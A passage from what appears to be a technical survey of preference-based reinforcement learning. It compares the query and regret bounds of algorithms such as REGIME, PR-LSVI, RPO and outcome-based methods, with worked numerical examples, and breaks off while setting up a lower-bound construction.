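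Zhan and colleagues took the idea of exploring first and asking later from practice. In InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, and PEBBLE, a method for training simulated robots, people label most of the data without waiting for the next round of training. Neither method has a guarantee about which trajectories to show people, and REGIME is meant to provide one.

### The four steps

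REGIME assumes a logistic link and a reward that is linear in known features. Each step of the episode has its own d features and d unknown weights, so φ(τ) has Hd entries. The agent does the following:

1. **Collect trajectories without feedback.** It explores until it has an accurate transition model, uses the model to choose n pairs of policies, and runs each policy for one episode.
2. **Ask for comparisons.** The judge compares the two trajectories of each pair. Several people can share the n questions and answer them in parallel.
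3. **Fit the reward.** The agent finds the weights that make the answers most likely, as LPbRL does, among all weights within known limits.
4. **Plan.** It computes the best policy for the fitted reward. It can reuse the transition model from step 1 or run any other efficient reinforcement learning algorithm.

To choose the pairs, the agent starts with M = λI. It finds the pair of policies with the largest uncertainty u(π, π′) = √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where z is the difference between their expected features. It then adds zzᵀ to M and repeats the process, n times in all. LPbRL uses the same measure but first rules out policies that cannot be the best. REGIME has no answers yet, so it considers every policy and can choose all n pairs before running any of them.

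### Why the agent covers differences

Let w be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, and π̂ the policy that REGIME returns. Since π̂ is the best policy under ŵ, (φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂))·ŵ is at most zero. Subtracting it from the true loss can only make the result larger:

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = (φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂))·w ≤ (φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂))·(w − ŵ)

Errors in ŵ therefore matter only along the difference between two policies' features, which is fortunate because comparisons provide information only about such differences. But the two policies are not known in advance, since π⋆ depends on the hidden reward and π̂ on answers the agent has not yet received, so the agent has to make the fitted reward accurate along the feature difference between every pair of policies.

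The selection rule does this. In each turn, no pair is more uncertain than the chosen one, and uncertainty only falls as M grows. At the end, the uncertainty of any pair is thus at most the average uncertainty of the chosen pairs. The standard argument for linear bandits bounds that average by √(2Hd log(1 + n/(Hd))/n). Multiplying by the error of ŵ, which is of order κ√(Hd) when measured with M, gives a loss of order κHd/√n. (A further term covers the gap between actual and expected features, which LPbRL also has to correct for.)

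### A design in two dimensions

Suppose that a household robot has two features, parcels delivered and gardens watered, and three policies. "Idle" has expected features (0, 0), "courier" has (4, 0), and "mixed" has (3, 1), since it gives up one parcel to water the garden. With λ = 1, the squared uncertainties change as follows:

| Pair | z | At the start | After 1 choice | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
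| Courier and idle | (4, 0) | 16 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mixed and idle | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Courier and mixed | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The agent begins with courier and idle, the pair that differs most. This comparison involves no watering, so the agent next chooses mixed and idle, and then courier and mixed. After three choices, the largest squared uncertainty is 0.62. If the agent had chosen courier and idle three times, it would be 1.18. (The theorem requires λ to be at least 16 here. The agent would then choose the first pair six times before another became equally uncertain.)

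The rule treats a large difference in features as informative, which suits a linear link better than a logistic one. Suppose a parcel is worth 0.5 and a watered garden 1. Mixed is then the best policy, worth 2.5, and courier is worth 2. If every episode matches its policy's expected features, courier beats idle 88% of the time and mixed beats idle 92% of the time. Both comparisons lie where the logistic curve is fairly flat. Mixed beats courier 62% of the time, where the curve is steep. Estimating the advantage of mixed over courier by comparing each with idle takes about 11 times as many answers as comparing them directly. REGIME cannot take this into account because it chooses its pairs before it has any information about the reward.

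### The number of comparisons

Theorem 1 requires n to be of order

λκ²B²R²H⁴d²/ε²

up to logarithms, where R and B bound the lengths of each step's feature and weight vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is then ε-optimal. Since λ has to be at least 4HR², the bound grows as H⁵.

The lemmas in the proof support a much smaller number. They bound the squared error of the fitted weights by a sum of order κ²Hd + H³dB²R², but the final formula multiplies the factors of the two terms. Keeping the sum gives (κ²H²d² + H⁴d²B²R²)/ε², which is about 500 times smaller with H = 5, B = R = 1 and κ = 150. The published value of κ also looks too large. Zhan and colleagues define κ over reward differences of up to r_max, the largest possible reward of a trajectory, but their formula, 2 + exp(2r_max) + exp(−2r_max), is the value for differences twice as large. For r_max = 5, their formula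 gives 22,000 instead of 150.

With either formula, the agent needs the same number of comparisons whether or not it knows the transitions. If it knows them, it needs only the 2n episodes that it shows the judge; otherwise, it has to explore first.

### Exploring without a reward

For environments with S states and A actions, Zhan and colleagues use the method from *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020). The method uses the same artificial rewards as PEPS to learn policies that reach each state at each step. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it with a random action at the target state, and records the episode.

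As in the analysis of PEPS, Jin and colleagues ignore states that are almost unreachable, meaning those that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). For every other state and any action, the probability that a recorded episode contains the pair is at least 1/(2SAH) times the highest probability that any policy can achieve. With S = 10, A = 2 and H = 5, a pair that some policy reaches half the time has at least a 1 in 400 chance of appearing in a recorded episode.

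After exploring without a reward for order H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, the agent can find an ε-optimal policy for any reward function it is given later. No algorithm can do this with fewer than order H²S²A/ε² episodes. An agent that knows the reward from the start needs only order H²SA/ε². Exploring without a reward adds a factor of S because every reachable transition might matter, so the agent can't concentrate on the ones that lead to high reward.

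REGIME needs the transition model to be accurate to about ε/√d, ignoring H, because errors in the expected features distort the choice of pairs as well as the final plan. This multiplies the exploration cost by d. Leaving out H, B, R and logarithms, REGIME needs

- (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of episodes
- κ²d²/ε² comparisons

In REGIME, only the number of episodes depends directly on the size of the environment. LPbRL needs about as many pairs of episodes as REGIME, but it requests a comparison for every pair. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and κ = 9.5, both algorithms need about 10 billion pairs of episodes. LPbRL also needs about 10 billion comparisons, while REGIME needs about 900,000.

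This advantage depends on having few features. With one feature for each state-action pair, d is 10,000 in this example, and REGIME needs about 900 billion comparisons, only 12 times fewer than LPbRL.

### Linear and low-rank environments

Theorem 1 works with any exploration method that returns a transition model whose expected error is small under every policy, so it does not require a table of states. Such methods exist for low-rank environments, where transition probabilities are linear in a few features that the agent does not know. The agent must still know the reward features. The number of comparisons remains κ²d²/ε², and the exploration method determines the number of episodes.

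In a linear MDP, learning a full transition model could bring back a dependence on S. REGIME uses the model only to compute expected features, so Zhan and colleagues estimate those features without it. Each entry of φ(π) is the expected total of an artificial reward that equals one feature at one step and is zero at every other step. The agent can estimate this total by regression from recorded episodes. To collect these episodes, it follows *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) and uses its uncertainty about each state and action as a reward, which leads it to unfamiliar parts of the environment.

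Theorem 2 again gives κ²d²/ε² comparisons. Exploration takes on the order of H⁹d⁵ log N_Π/ε² episodes, where N_Π is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class. For a class that Zhan and colleagues show contains a nearly optimal policy, log N_Π is of order H²d, so the number of episodes is of order H¹¹d⁶/ε². This number does not depend on S, but it is about 5 × 10¹⁵ when H = 5, d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

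### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

To avoid a κ that grows exponentially with H, Zhan and colleagues also consider a judge who compares two actions in the same state. The judge's answer depends on each action's advantage, which is the negative of the reward lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. They assume the advantage is linear in known features.

Let κ_adv be the largest value of 1/σ′ over differences in advantage. If H = 20 and each step can give a reward of up to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 20, and κ is about 500 million. If a single wrong action never lowers the expected total reward by more than 2, κ_adv is 9.5. This constant is much smaller than κ whenever an agent can recover from a mistake, but it is also very large if one action can lose almost the whole reward.

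Theorem 3 assumes known transitions and requires order κ_adv²B²R⁴H²d²/ε² comparisons for each step of the episode, so H times as many in total. Each comparison takes one episode to reach a state. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, so it needs no planning.

The judge does the planning instead. To compare two chess moves, for example, a person would have to know how the game would continue under perfect play. If people judge actions by how they themselves would continue, their answers describe a different quantity and the theorem no longer applies.

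### Kong and Yang's active reward learning

Kong and Yang had already separated exploration from feedback in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, where the agent asks a judge about single state-action pairs. Each pair is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and the judge's label may be wrong. The agent first explores without a reward. Then, for each step of the episode, it selects questions from the state-action pairs it has recorded, always picking the pair on which the plausible models of the judge differ most. These choices do not depend on the labels, so the judge can answer all the questions in one batch.

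The number of labels is of order H·dim²/Δ², where dim measures the complexity of the class of judge models through its eluder dimension and covering numbers. For d linear features, dim is of order d. The target accuracy ε does not appear in this expression, whereas REGIME's bound contains 1/ε² because two policies may differ in value by barely more than ε, and the fitted reward must be precise enough to distinguish them.

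Kong and Yang remove ε by assuming a margin Δ. For every state and action, the probability of the label "good" must differ from one half by more than Δ. The agent then needs to know only whether each probability is above or below one half. Once the plausible models agree to within Δ on all recorded state-action pairs, rounding gives the exact reward of each pair, so the agent needs no more labels. BSAD's bound on episodes similarly replaced ε with a gap.

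With H = 5, dim = 10 and a judge who is right at least 80% of the time (Δ = 0.3), the formula gives about 5,600 labels for any ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With Δ = 0.01, it gives 5 million. The assumption also excludes borderline cases. If states vary continuously and the judge's probabilities change smoothly from mostly "good" to mostly "bad", they must pass through one half, so no positive Δ satisfies the assumption. Kong and Yang say that a weaker noise condition is enough, but the simple bound requires the margin.

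The number of episodes still depends on ε, because the agent has to learn the transitions as precisely as before. For finite states and actions, it is of order H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε.

In a small simulated environment, the agent needed about 70 labels to find a 0.02-optimal policy when it chose its questions this way, and about 200 when it did not choose them. With Δ = 0.05, finding a 0.01-optimal policy took about 150 labels and 2,000 environment steps. The bound overestimates the number of labels needed in this case, since its 1/Δ² factor alone is 400.

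### What one batch gains and loses

Asking all the questions at once means that people don't have to wait for the agent, and researchers can tune the later steps of REGIME without going back to the judge. REGIME also uses only one answer per pair, so it does not need the independent repeated answers that P2R relies on.

The agent can also reuse the exploratory data if a second judge wants something else from the robot. It shows this judge the same pairs, fits new weights and plans again without running another episode. The new judge still has to answer all n questions, and the new reward must be linear in the same features. Kong and Yang's data can be reused in the same way, and the number of episodes grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks.

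REGIME's main drawback is its high regret. While exploring, the agent chooses policies for the information they provide, regardless of reward, so its regret can grow linearly with the number of exploratory episodes. With the best choice of exploration time, total regret is of order T^(2/3), which matches PEPS but is worse than the √T of LPbRL. REGIME is therefore a reasonable choice in a simulator but a poor one for clinical trials.

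A single batch also prevents the agent from using early answers to choose later questions. A few answers would show that the household robot should not be idle, and an adaptive agent could then use the remaining questions to compare courier with mixed. REGIME keeps comparing both with idle. In a large environment, it may use most of its episodes and questions on behaviour that no good policy would show.

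Later work reduces the number of exploration episodes needed in some cases. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) shows that order H³SA/ε² episodes are enough when the reward functions do not depend on the agent's data and their number is polynomial in S, A and H. This is a factor of S fewer than the H³S²A/ε² its method needs for arbitrary rewards. REGIME cannot use the smaller bound directly, because its fitted reward depends on pairs that it chose with its exploratory data. Planning with fresh data would remove that dependence, but choosing the pairs would still require the expected features of every policy, which the guarantee for a fixed list of rewards does not provide.

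For linear MDPs, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, prove that not knowing the reward does not worsen the leading-order dependence on d. Their algorithm needs order d²H⁵/ε² episodes of exploration, plus a term of order d^4.5·H⁶/ε, and even an agent that knows the reward needs order d²H²/ε² in the worst case. The algorithm saves episodes by accepting larger errors in directions that are hard to reach. If policies reach a direction with probability at most 1/8, an error eight times as large does no more harm, so 1/64 as many observations are enough. Each observation takes eight times as many episodes to collect, so the total number of episodes falls to an eighth.

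With H = 5, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two terms add up to about 5 billion episodes, a million times fewer than in Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove only that the agent can find a good policy for each reward, so using their method in REGIME would need a further argument about expected features.

Choosing the pairs also requires the same impractical search over policies as in LPbRL. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace this search with random draws of the reward weights and ordinary planning. The pure-exploration version of their algorithm needs on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons, which is fewer than κ²d²/ε² when d is smaller than κ. The draws do not depend on the judge's answers, so the judge could still answer in one batch, but this version's regret can also grow linearly.

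*UBP2* (2026) has no separate exploration phase. Its agent starts without recorded episodes or a pretrained model and learns the environment and the reward together, using its uncertainty to guide exploration. The judge's answers can influence where the agent explores next, but the judge has to be available throughout training.

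## Random exploration with selective queries: PR-LSVI and RPO

REGIME needs few comparisons but loses a lot of reward while it explores. LPbRL keeps regret low but requests a comparison after every pair of episodes. Both rely on a search over pairs of policies, for which no efficient method is known. Wu and Sun, whose Thompson sampling algorithm PbTS has a Bayesian regret bound, also designed Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration (PR-LSVI), which addresses all of these problems in linear MDPs. They describe it as the first algorithm for learning from comparisons with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, and say that no earlier algorithm had both even in tabular MDPs.

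### One round of PR-LSVI

The hidden reward of a trajectory is w·φ(τ). Here φ(τ) adds up the known features of the individual steps and has length at most 1, and the unknown w has length at most W. The agent knows the link function. In each round, it does the following:

1. It fits ŵ by maximum likelihood to the comparisons it has requested so far.
2. It draws a random reward vector w̃ from a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance s²M⁻¹. M is I + Σ xxᵀ, summed over the requested comparisons, and s sets the amount of noise.
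3. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it predicts the value of the next state by linear regression on past transitions and adds normal noise to the regression weights. An action's value is its reward under w̃ plus this noisy prediction.
4. It chooses the policy π₁ that takes the action with the highest value in every state. For π₂, it reuses π₁ from the previous round.
5. It runs both policies and requests a comparison only if random reward draws disagree enough about the two trajectories.

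The noise in step 3 can make the predicted value of an unfamiliar action far larger than any reward the agent could collect, and the regression passes the error back to earlier steps. PR-LSVI therefore measures how unfamiliar each state-action pair is. When this measure is above a cutoff, PR-LSVI replaces the prediction with H − h, the most reward the agent could still collect after step h. Between half the cutoff and the cutoff, it blends the two values. Wu and Sun point out that clipping every prediction to the possible range, though simpler, would bias the noise in a way that is hard to handle in their proof.

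### Why noise can replace the search

Value iteration cannot maximise an optimistic bonus such as √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where z is the difference in expected features, because the bonus is not a sum over steps. Suppose there is one feature, M = 1, and a trajectory's two steps contribute 1 and −1 to z. Each step alone would give a bonus of 1, but together they give 0.

As in PROSTO, random noise avoids the problem by giving each step a reward, here φ(s, a)·w̃, that ordinary planning can add up. The noise changes the estimated advantage by z·(w̃ − ŵ), which has a standard deviation of s√(zᵀM⁻¹z), equal to the optimistic bonus up to a constant factor. With at least a constant probability, the noise is large enough and in the right direction to make the agent as optimistic as it needs to be.

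As in PbTS, the agent reuses the previous policy as π₂, so it fixes π₂ before drawing the noise, as the proof requires. Christiano and colleagues took both trajectories from the same policy, which produces nearly identical pairs once the policy becomes almost deterministic. Wu and Sun point out that pairing the latest policy with an older one reduces this risk.

### When the agent requests a comparison

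Let x be the difference between the features of the two trajectories. As in PbTS, the agent requests a comparison only if the expected disagreement between two independent reward draws, |x·(w₁ − w₂)|, exceeds a threshold u. For normal draws, the expected disagreement is

(2/√π) · s√(xᵀM⁻¹x) ≈ 1.13 · s√(xᵀM⁻¹x)

In the household robot example, suppose that s = 1, u = 0.2, and M is 100 in the direction of parcels, 4 in the direction of gardens, and 0 elsewhere. If two trajectories differ by one parcel, the expected disagreement is 1.13/√100 = 0.11, which is below u, so the agent does not request a comparison. If they differ by one garden, it is 1.13/√4 = 0.56, which is above u, so the agent requests one. Each answer about a garden adds 1 to M in that direction, so the garden requests stop after 28 answers. With u = 0.1, they would stop after 124.

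The agent can estimate the expected disagreement by sampling rewards and averaging how much they disagree, even when no formula is available. Earlier active learning methods usually search a confidence set for the two plausible rewards that disagree most, which can be intractable.

### The regret and query bounds

Let G = √(κ + W²). Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(T) = Õ(u√d · T + d³H^(5/2)G√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)G³)

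Comparisons = Õ(d⁴G⁴/u²)

The first regret term comes from the comparisons that the agent skips. When the agent skips a comparison, two draws differ by less than u on average, but the draw that the agent plans with can be wrong by about u√d. This is because the agent chooses its policy after making the draw, so the policy can favour the direction in which the draw's error is largest. The second term comes from learning the reward and the transitions, and the third comes from visits to state-action pairs whose values the agent truncates.

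G contains √κ, whereas κ multiplies the reward term in LPbRL's bound. The factor κ in LPbRL's analysis comes from the flat parts of the logistic curve. But the judge's answers are also less noisy there, because one of the two answers is nearly certain. Maximum likelihood accounts for this lower noise, so it loses only a factor of √κ in precision.

### Trading regret for comparisons

To see the trade-off, set u = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½. Leaving out everything except T, regret is of order T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons is of order T^(2β). For a million rounds, this gives:

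| β | Regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 3/8 | 5,600 | 31,600 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can improve on these exponents in general. Every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem. If an algorithm guarantees expected regret of order T^(1−β), it needs at least order T^(2β) comparisons on some problem. The proof is for contextual dueling bandits, in which every episode has one step and the agent does not control the next state. Since these are a special case of linear MDPs, the limit applies to PR-LSVI too.

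A problem with two actions shows where the exponents come from. Suppose one action is better by T^(−β), but the agent does not know which. Finding out takes about T^(2β) comparisons, because the judge's answers are only slightly more likely to favour the better action. An agent that requests far fewer has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses T^(−β) in each of T rounds, or T^(1−β) in total.

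In this problem, the gap between the actions shrinks as T grows, but an agent can do much better if the gap is fixed. AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function that fits the past answers and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If only one action remains for the current state, the agent plays it as both options, which adds no regret and needs no answer. If several remain, it compares two of them.

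Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best action is preferred to any other, over all states, and let d now be the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions. AURORA's regret is of order min(√T, d/Δ), and it requests on the order of min(T, d²/Δ²) comparisons, without knowing Δ in advance. With d = 10, Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the regret is 100 and the number of comparisons is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. PR-LSVI has no such guarantee for easy problems, and its threshold has to be set in advance.

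For problems with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step. Their judge prefers the action that would lead to more reward if the judge took over afterwards. REGIME's theorem for comparisons of actions does not cover this case. The agent's regret is measured against the judge's policy rather than the best policy. The agent can surpass the judge, because a judge who acts imperfectly may still recognise a better next action.

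### Where the dependence on dimension is loose

The lower bound matches PR-LSVI only in T, and Wu and Sun acknowledge that the other factors may be too large. Suppose d = 10, H = 5 and W = 1, so κ is about 9.5 and no trajectory has a total reward above 1. The second regret term is then about 180,000√T, and the third is about 75 trillion. The bound is uninformative until T is larger than that, because even an agent that earned no reward would lose at most 1 per episode. The figures for a million rounds therefore show only how the two quantities scale.

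Part of the d³ comes from the sampled values. A sampled reward can be far from ŵ, so the proof allows for values as large as order HdG, although no policy is worth more than H. The planning noise must cover the resulting regression errors, which adds a factor of dG to both the noise and the second regret term. The large noise also makes the truncation cutoff very low, at 1/(d^(5/2)H^(3/2)G). In a tabular problem, the agent would treat an action in a given state as if it led to the largest possible reward until it had tried that action there about 130 million times.

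The standard argument for linear bandits gives a tighter bound on the number of comparisons. Each requested comparison has xᵀM⁻¹x of at least about u²/s², and these values sum to at most order d over all requested comparisons, so the agent requests at most order ds²/u² comparisons. Since s² is of order dG², this is d²G²/u² instead of d⁴G⁴/u². In the example, the bound falls from 1.1 million/u² to about 1,050/u².

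### RPO: planning as a subroutine

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the random reward but use any standard reinforcement learning routine for planning. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), applies to any environment if the link is logistic and the reward is linear in known features. They analyse episodes with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less, and state that the results carry over to a fixed horizon.

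In each round, RPO fits ŵ by maximum likelihood and draws w̃ from a normal distribution centered at ŵ, with covariance equal to M⁻¹ times the squared radius of the confidence set. A typical draw therefore lands about √d times as far from ŵ as the edge of the confidence set, which is why the set is called inflated. The routine then returns a policy within 1/√T of the best one for w̃. The agent runs this policy and the previous round's policy, then asks the judge to compare the two trajectories.

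A short proof shows that this explores enough. For a reward vector w, let f(w) be the largest advantage that any policy has over π₂. As a maximum of linear functions, f is convex, so it reaches its largest value over the confidence set at a point on the boundary. A draw that goes at least that far from ŵ in the same direction has at least as large a value of f. The chance of this is at least the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1, about 16% (the paper uses a lower bound of 8.6%). So f is at least as large for a fixed share of the draws as for the true reward, and the loss in every round is at most a constant times the average uncertainty about the chosen pair.

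Theorem 3.4 bounds the regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by order

√(κd³T log³(dT/δ))

The bound grows with dimension as d^(3/2), compared with d³ for PR-LSVI. With d = 10 and κ = 9.5, it is about 97√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which corresponds to an average loss of 0.1 per round after about 950,000 rounds.

RPO compares less favourably with PR-LSVI than their regret bounds suggest. PR-LSVI's bound includes the regret from learning the transitions, whereas RPO's counts only the two policies that the agent runs in each round and omits any episodes that the routine needs for its own learning. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 5 and T = 10,000, the routine has to be accurate to 0.01. UCBVI-BF would need about 25 million episodes per call to achieve that, and RPO calls the routine 10,000 times. Exploring once without a reward, as in REGIME, would reduce the total to a few hundred million episodes,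 but the agent would still perform badly during them. RPO's regret bound is therefore most meaningful when the agent can practise in a simulator or already knows the transitions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the policy optimisation methods people use in practice do not explore without a reward and often need many samples.

For pure exploration, RPO centres the draws on zero instead of ŵ. The agent then ignores what it has learned about which policies are good and follows random rewards that are largest in uncertain directions. At the end, it averages all its estimates of w and returns the best policy for the average. Theorem 3.5 bounds this policy's shortfall by order √(κd³/T), up to logarithmic factors. In the example, reaching ε = 0.1 again takes about 950,000 comparisons, close to REGIME's 900,000.

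### Batches of comparisons

RPO still requests a comparison in every round. A second version, LRPO-OD, collects pairs in batches and then selects which of them to show the judge. It measures information by the determinant of M, which grows as the confidence ellipsoid shrinks. A batch ends once comparing every pair in it would have increased the determinant by a factor of more than 1 + C. During a batch, the agent keeps its estimate of w fixed and runs the best policy for that estimate against policies for new random draws.

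At the end of the batch, the agent chooses comparisons by D-optimal design, a statistical method that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. It repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and may pick the same pair again. It stops when the determinant is as large as it would be after comparing every pair once, or when it has chosen as many comparisons as there are pairs.

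Suppose there is one feature, M = 1 and C = 1. The first 99 pairs in the batch differ by 0.1 in this feature, and the last pair differs by 1. Comparing every pair once would raise M to 1 + 99 · 0.01 + 1 = 2.99. Comparing only the last pair, twice, raises it to 3, so two answers replace a hundred. The judge has to answer independently both times, which is also a problem for P2R. Like REGIME, the method has the weakness that it favours pairs with large feature differences even where the logistic curve is flat.

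Theorem 4.1 gives the same regret bound as before with an extra factor of √(1 + C). It limits the number of batches to about (d/log(1 + C)) · log(1 + T/d) when trajectory features have length at most 1. With d = 10, C = 1 and a million rounds, that makes 166 batches of about 6,000 pairs on average, and several people can work on a batch at the same time. (The proof assumes that the greedy choice always reaches the full determinant. It guarantees only 63% of the best possible gain in the logarithm, so the limit should be about 1.6 times higher.)

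The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will need fewer comparisons than rounds. The lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues rules out such a guarantee if regret is to stay at √T. Any reduction in comparisons depends on how much the pairs in a batch repeat one another.

### Tests on a simulated cart

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on Cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A simulated judge compared trajectories based on the simulator's built-in reward. Each run had 30 rounds of five trajectory pairs, so at most 150 comparisons. The routine was PPO, a widely used policy optimisation method. Over ten runs, RPO and two batched versions, with and without optimal design, performed about as well as PPO with the true reward. The version with optimal design, LRPO-OD, reached the highest performance and used the fewest comparisons.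 The pure exploration version also produced competitive final policies, but the agent performed poorly during training, as the theory predicts.

They point out that PPO with the true reward looked up that reward 4,915,200 times. But those lookups came from 50 PPO steps, and RPO ran 30 PPO steps in each of its 30 rounds. If every step collected the same amount of data, RPO needed 18 times as much simulation. The extra simulation is worthwhile when people supply the comparisons and simulation is fast (a full run took under three minutes on one graphics card), but Cartpole is an easy task. The tests also used a smaller, hand-set amount of noise that does not include κ, and did not compare RPO with PR-LSVI or any other algorithm that learns from comparisons.

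### How many answers a given problem needs

D-optimal design and PR-LSVI's threshold both depend on how uncertain the estimate for a pair is, not on whether the better trajectory is already clear. If the estimated difference is 5 and the error is at most 1, the better trajectory is clear, yet both methods may still select the pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, base their method on this observation. In their setting, the agent has a fixed pool of pairs of language model responses and must correctly predict the preferred response in every pair.

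Their greedy rule selects the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest across zero, and stops querying a pair once its interval lies entirely on one side. Suppose there are d pairs with unrelated features, and the reward difference is 1 in all but one, where it is ε. A rule based only on interval widths queries the pairs almost evenly and needs order d/ε² answers, whereas the greedy rule needs order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

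Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound specific to each problem, whereas the bound of Sekhari and colleagues concerns the worst case. The agent has to collect enough evidence to rule out every alternative reward vector that reverses the preferred response in at least one pair. The evidence from each answer is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities under the true reward and under the alternative. The bound is log(1/(2.4δ)) divided by the average evidence per answer against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the agent spreads its questions over the pairs optimally.

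Their second algorithm, based on experimental design, comes close to this limit. The main quantity in its upper bound is at most κ/8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. This factor is 1.2 if reward differences are at most 2, and 19 if they can reach 5. The comparison leaves out logarithms and further terms of order κd², which do not depend on how close the pairs are.

These results do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. They assume the pool of pairs already exists, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to explore an environment to produce its pairs. Knowing the winner of every pair is also not enough when outcomes are random, as the lottery example showed.

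## Feedback only at the end of an episode: what it can cost

An agent that learns from trajectory comparisons loses information in two ways, because it receives comparisons instead of numbers and one signal per episode instead of one per step. P2R's guarantee covers only the loss from replacing numbers with comparisons, because it takes the base algorithm's number of episodes as given. When the judge compares whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues require a base algorithm that learns from one number per episode. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* studies how many episodes such an algorithm needs. It presents an algorithm that works in many large environments, and it constructs a problem in which every such algorithm needs exponentially many episodes.

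### Coverability

How much harder it is to learn from feedback given only at the end of an episode depends on coverability, which measures how well a single distribution can cover the states and actions that different policies reach. Let P(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of that pair under a fixed distribution μ. The coverability C is the largest ratio P(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs, steps and policies, where μ is chosen for each step to make the largest ratio as small as possible.

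The ratio never exceeds C only if μ(s, a) is at least 1/C times the highest probability with which any policy reaches the pair. Since μ sums to 1, C equals the sum of these highest probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. With S states and A actions, C is at most SA, but it can be much smaller. If customers arrive at random and the agent only chooses one of A offers for each, C is at most A, even with a million kinds of customer. If each of a million first actions leads to a different state, C is at least a million.

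### Learning rewards and values together

The agent starts with a class of possible reward functions and a class of possible Q-functions. In each round, it does the following:

1. It chooses a reward function and a Q-function together. It looks for a high predicted value at the start of the episode, but subtracts a penalty if the reward function fits the observed totals badly and another if the Q-function has large Bellman errors under that reward function.
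2. It takes the policy π that always picks the action with the highest Q-value.
3. It runs H episodes. In the h-th, it follows π for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. It records each trajectory and its total reward.

The switches help to assign credit to individual steps. Episodes that switch after step h follow the same policy until step h as those that switch after step h − 1, so the difference between their average totals shows how much π's action at step h gains over the reference policy's action. This turns an error about a whole trajectory into errors about single states and actions, which coverability can control.

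The agent has to choose the two functions together because a reward function that fits all the data can still be wrong about an untried action. Suppose that both actions in the first state lead to the same second state, and that two reward functions are possible:

| | First step | Second step, action a | Second step, action b | Total with a | Total with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
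| Alternative | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has tried only b sees totals of 0.39, which fit both the true reward and the alternative. If it settles on the alternative first and then plans, it keeps choosing b and never sees the total for a that would correct it. It then loses 0.01 in every episode, even if it explores optimistically with GOLF. An agent that chooses the reward and value functions together tries a, because the true reward also fits the data and allows a higher total of 0.40.

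If no trajectory has a total reward above 1, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after order CdH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms, where d is the number of parameters in the function classes. With C = 20, d = 10, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, CdH³/ε² is 2.5 million. The bound is about H times GOLF's bound with per-step rewards, and it does not require linear rewards or a small eluder dimension. However, the classes must contain the true functions, and a further class must contain the Bellman update of every candidate Q-function under every candidate reward.

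Choosing the functions is also a hard optimisation problem, with a minimisation nested inside a maximisation. Deterministic transitions make it simpler, because the reward of a step is then exactly the Q-value of the action taken minus the best Q-value in the next state. A Q-function therefore determines the reward of every trajectory, and the agent needs no separate reward class, reference policy or Bellman update condition. However, its bound grows as H⁴ instead of H³.

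### From totals to comparisons

To learn from comparisons, the agent runs the reference policy alongside each of the H episodes and asks the judge to compare the two trajectories. It replaces the squared error on totals with the logistic loss on the judge's answers. Like P-OMLE, it maximises a predicted advantage instead of the predicted value, and here the advantage is over the reference policy.

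The bound depends on C, d, H and ε in the same way, but the proof introduces an extra factor of 4e^(2β)/β², where β is the number by which the judge's logistic link multiplies differences in total reward. The extra factor is about 3,500 for β = 5 and 19 million for β = 10. The agent also requests a comparison for every pair of episodes, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

### How a total can hide the reward

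The exponential separation uses a problem with two steps and known, deterministic transitions:

1. Take N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, no two of which have an inner product above 2/3. N can grow exponentially with d. With d = 200, there is room for at least 4 × 10¹⁷ such vectors.
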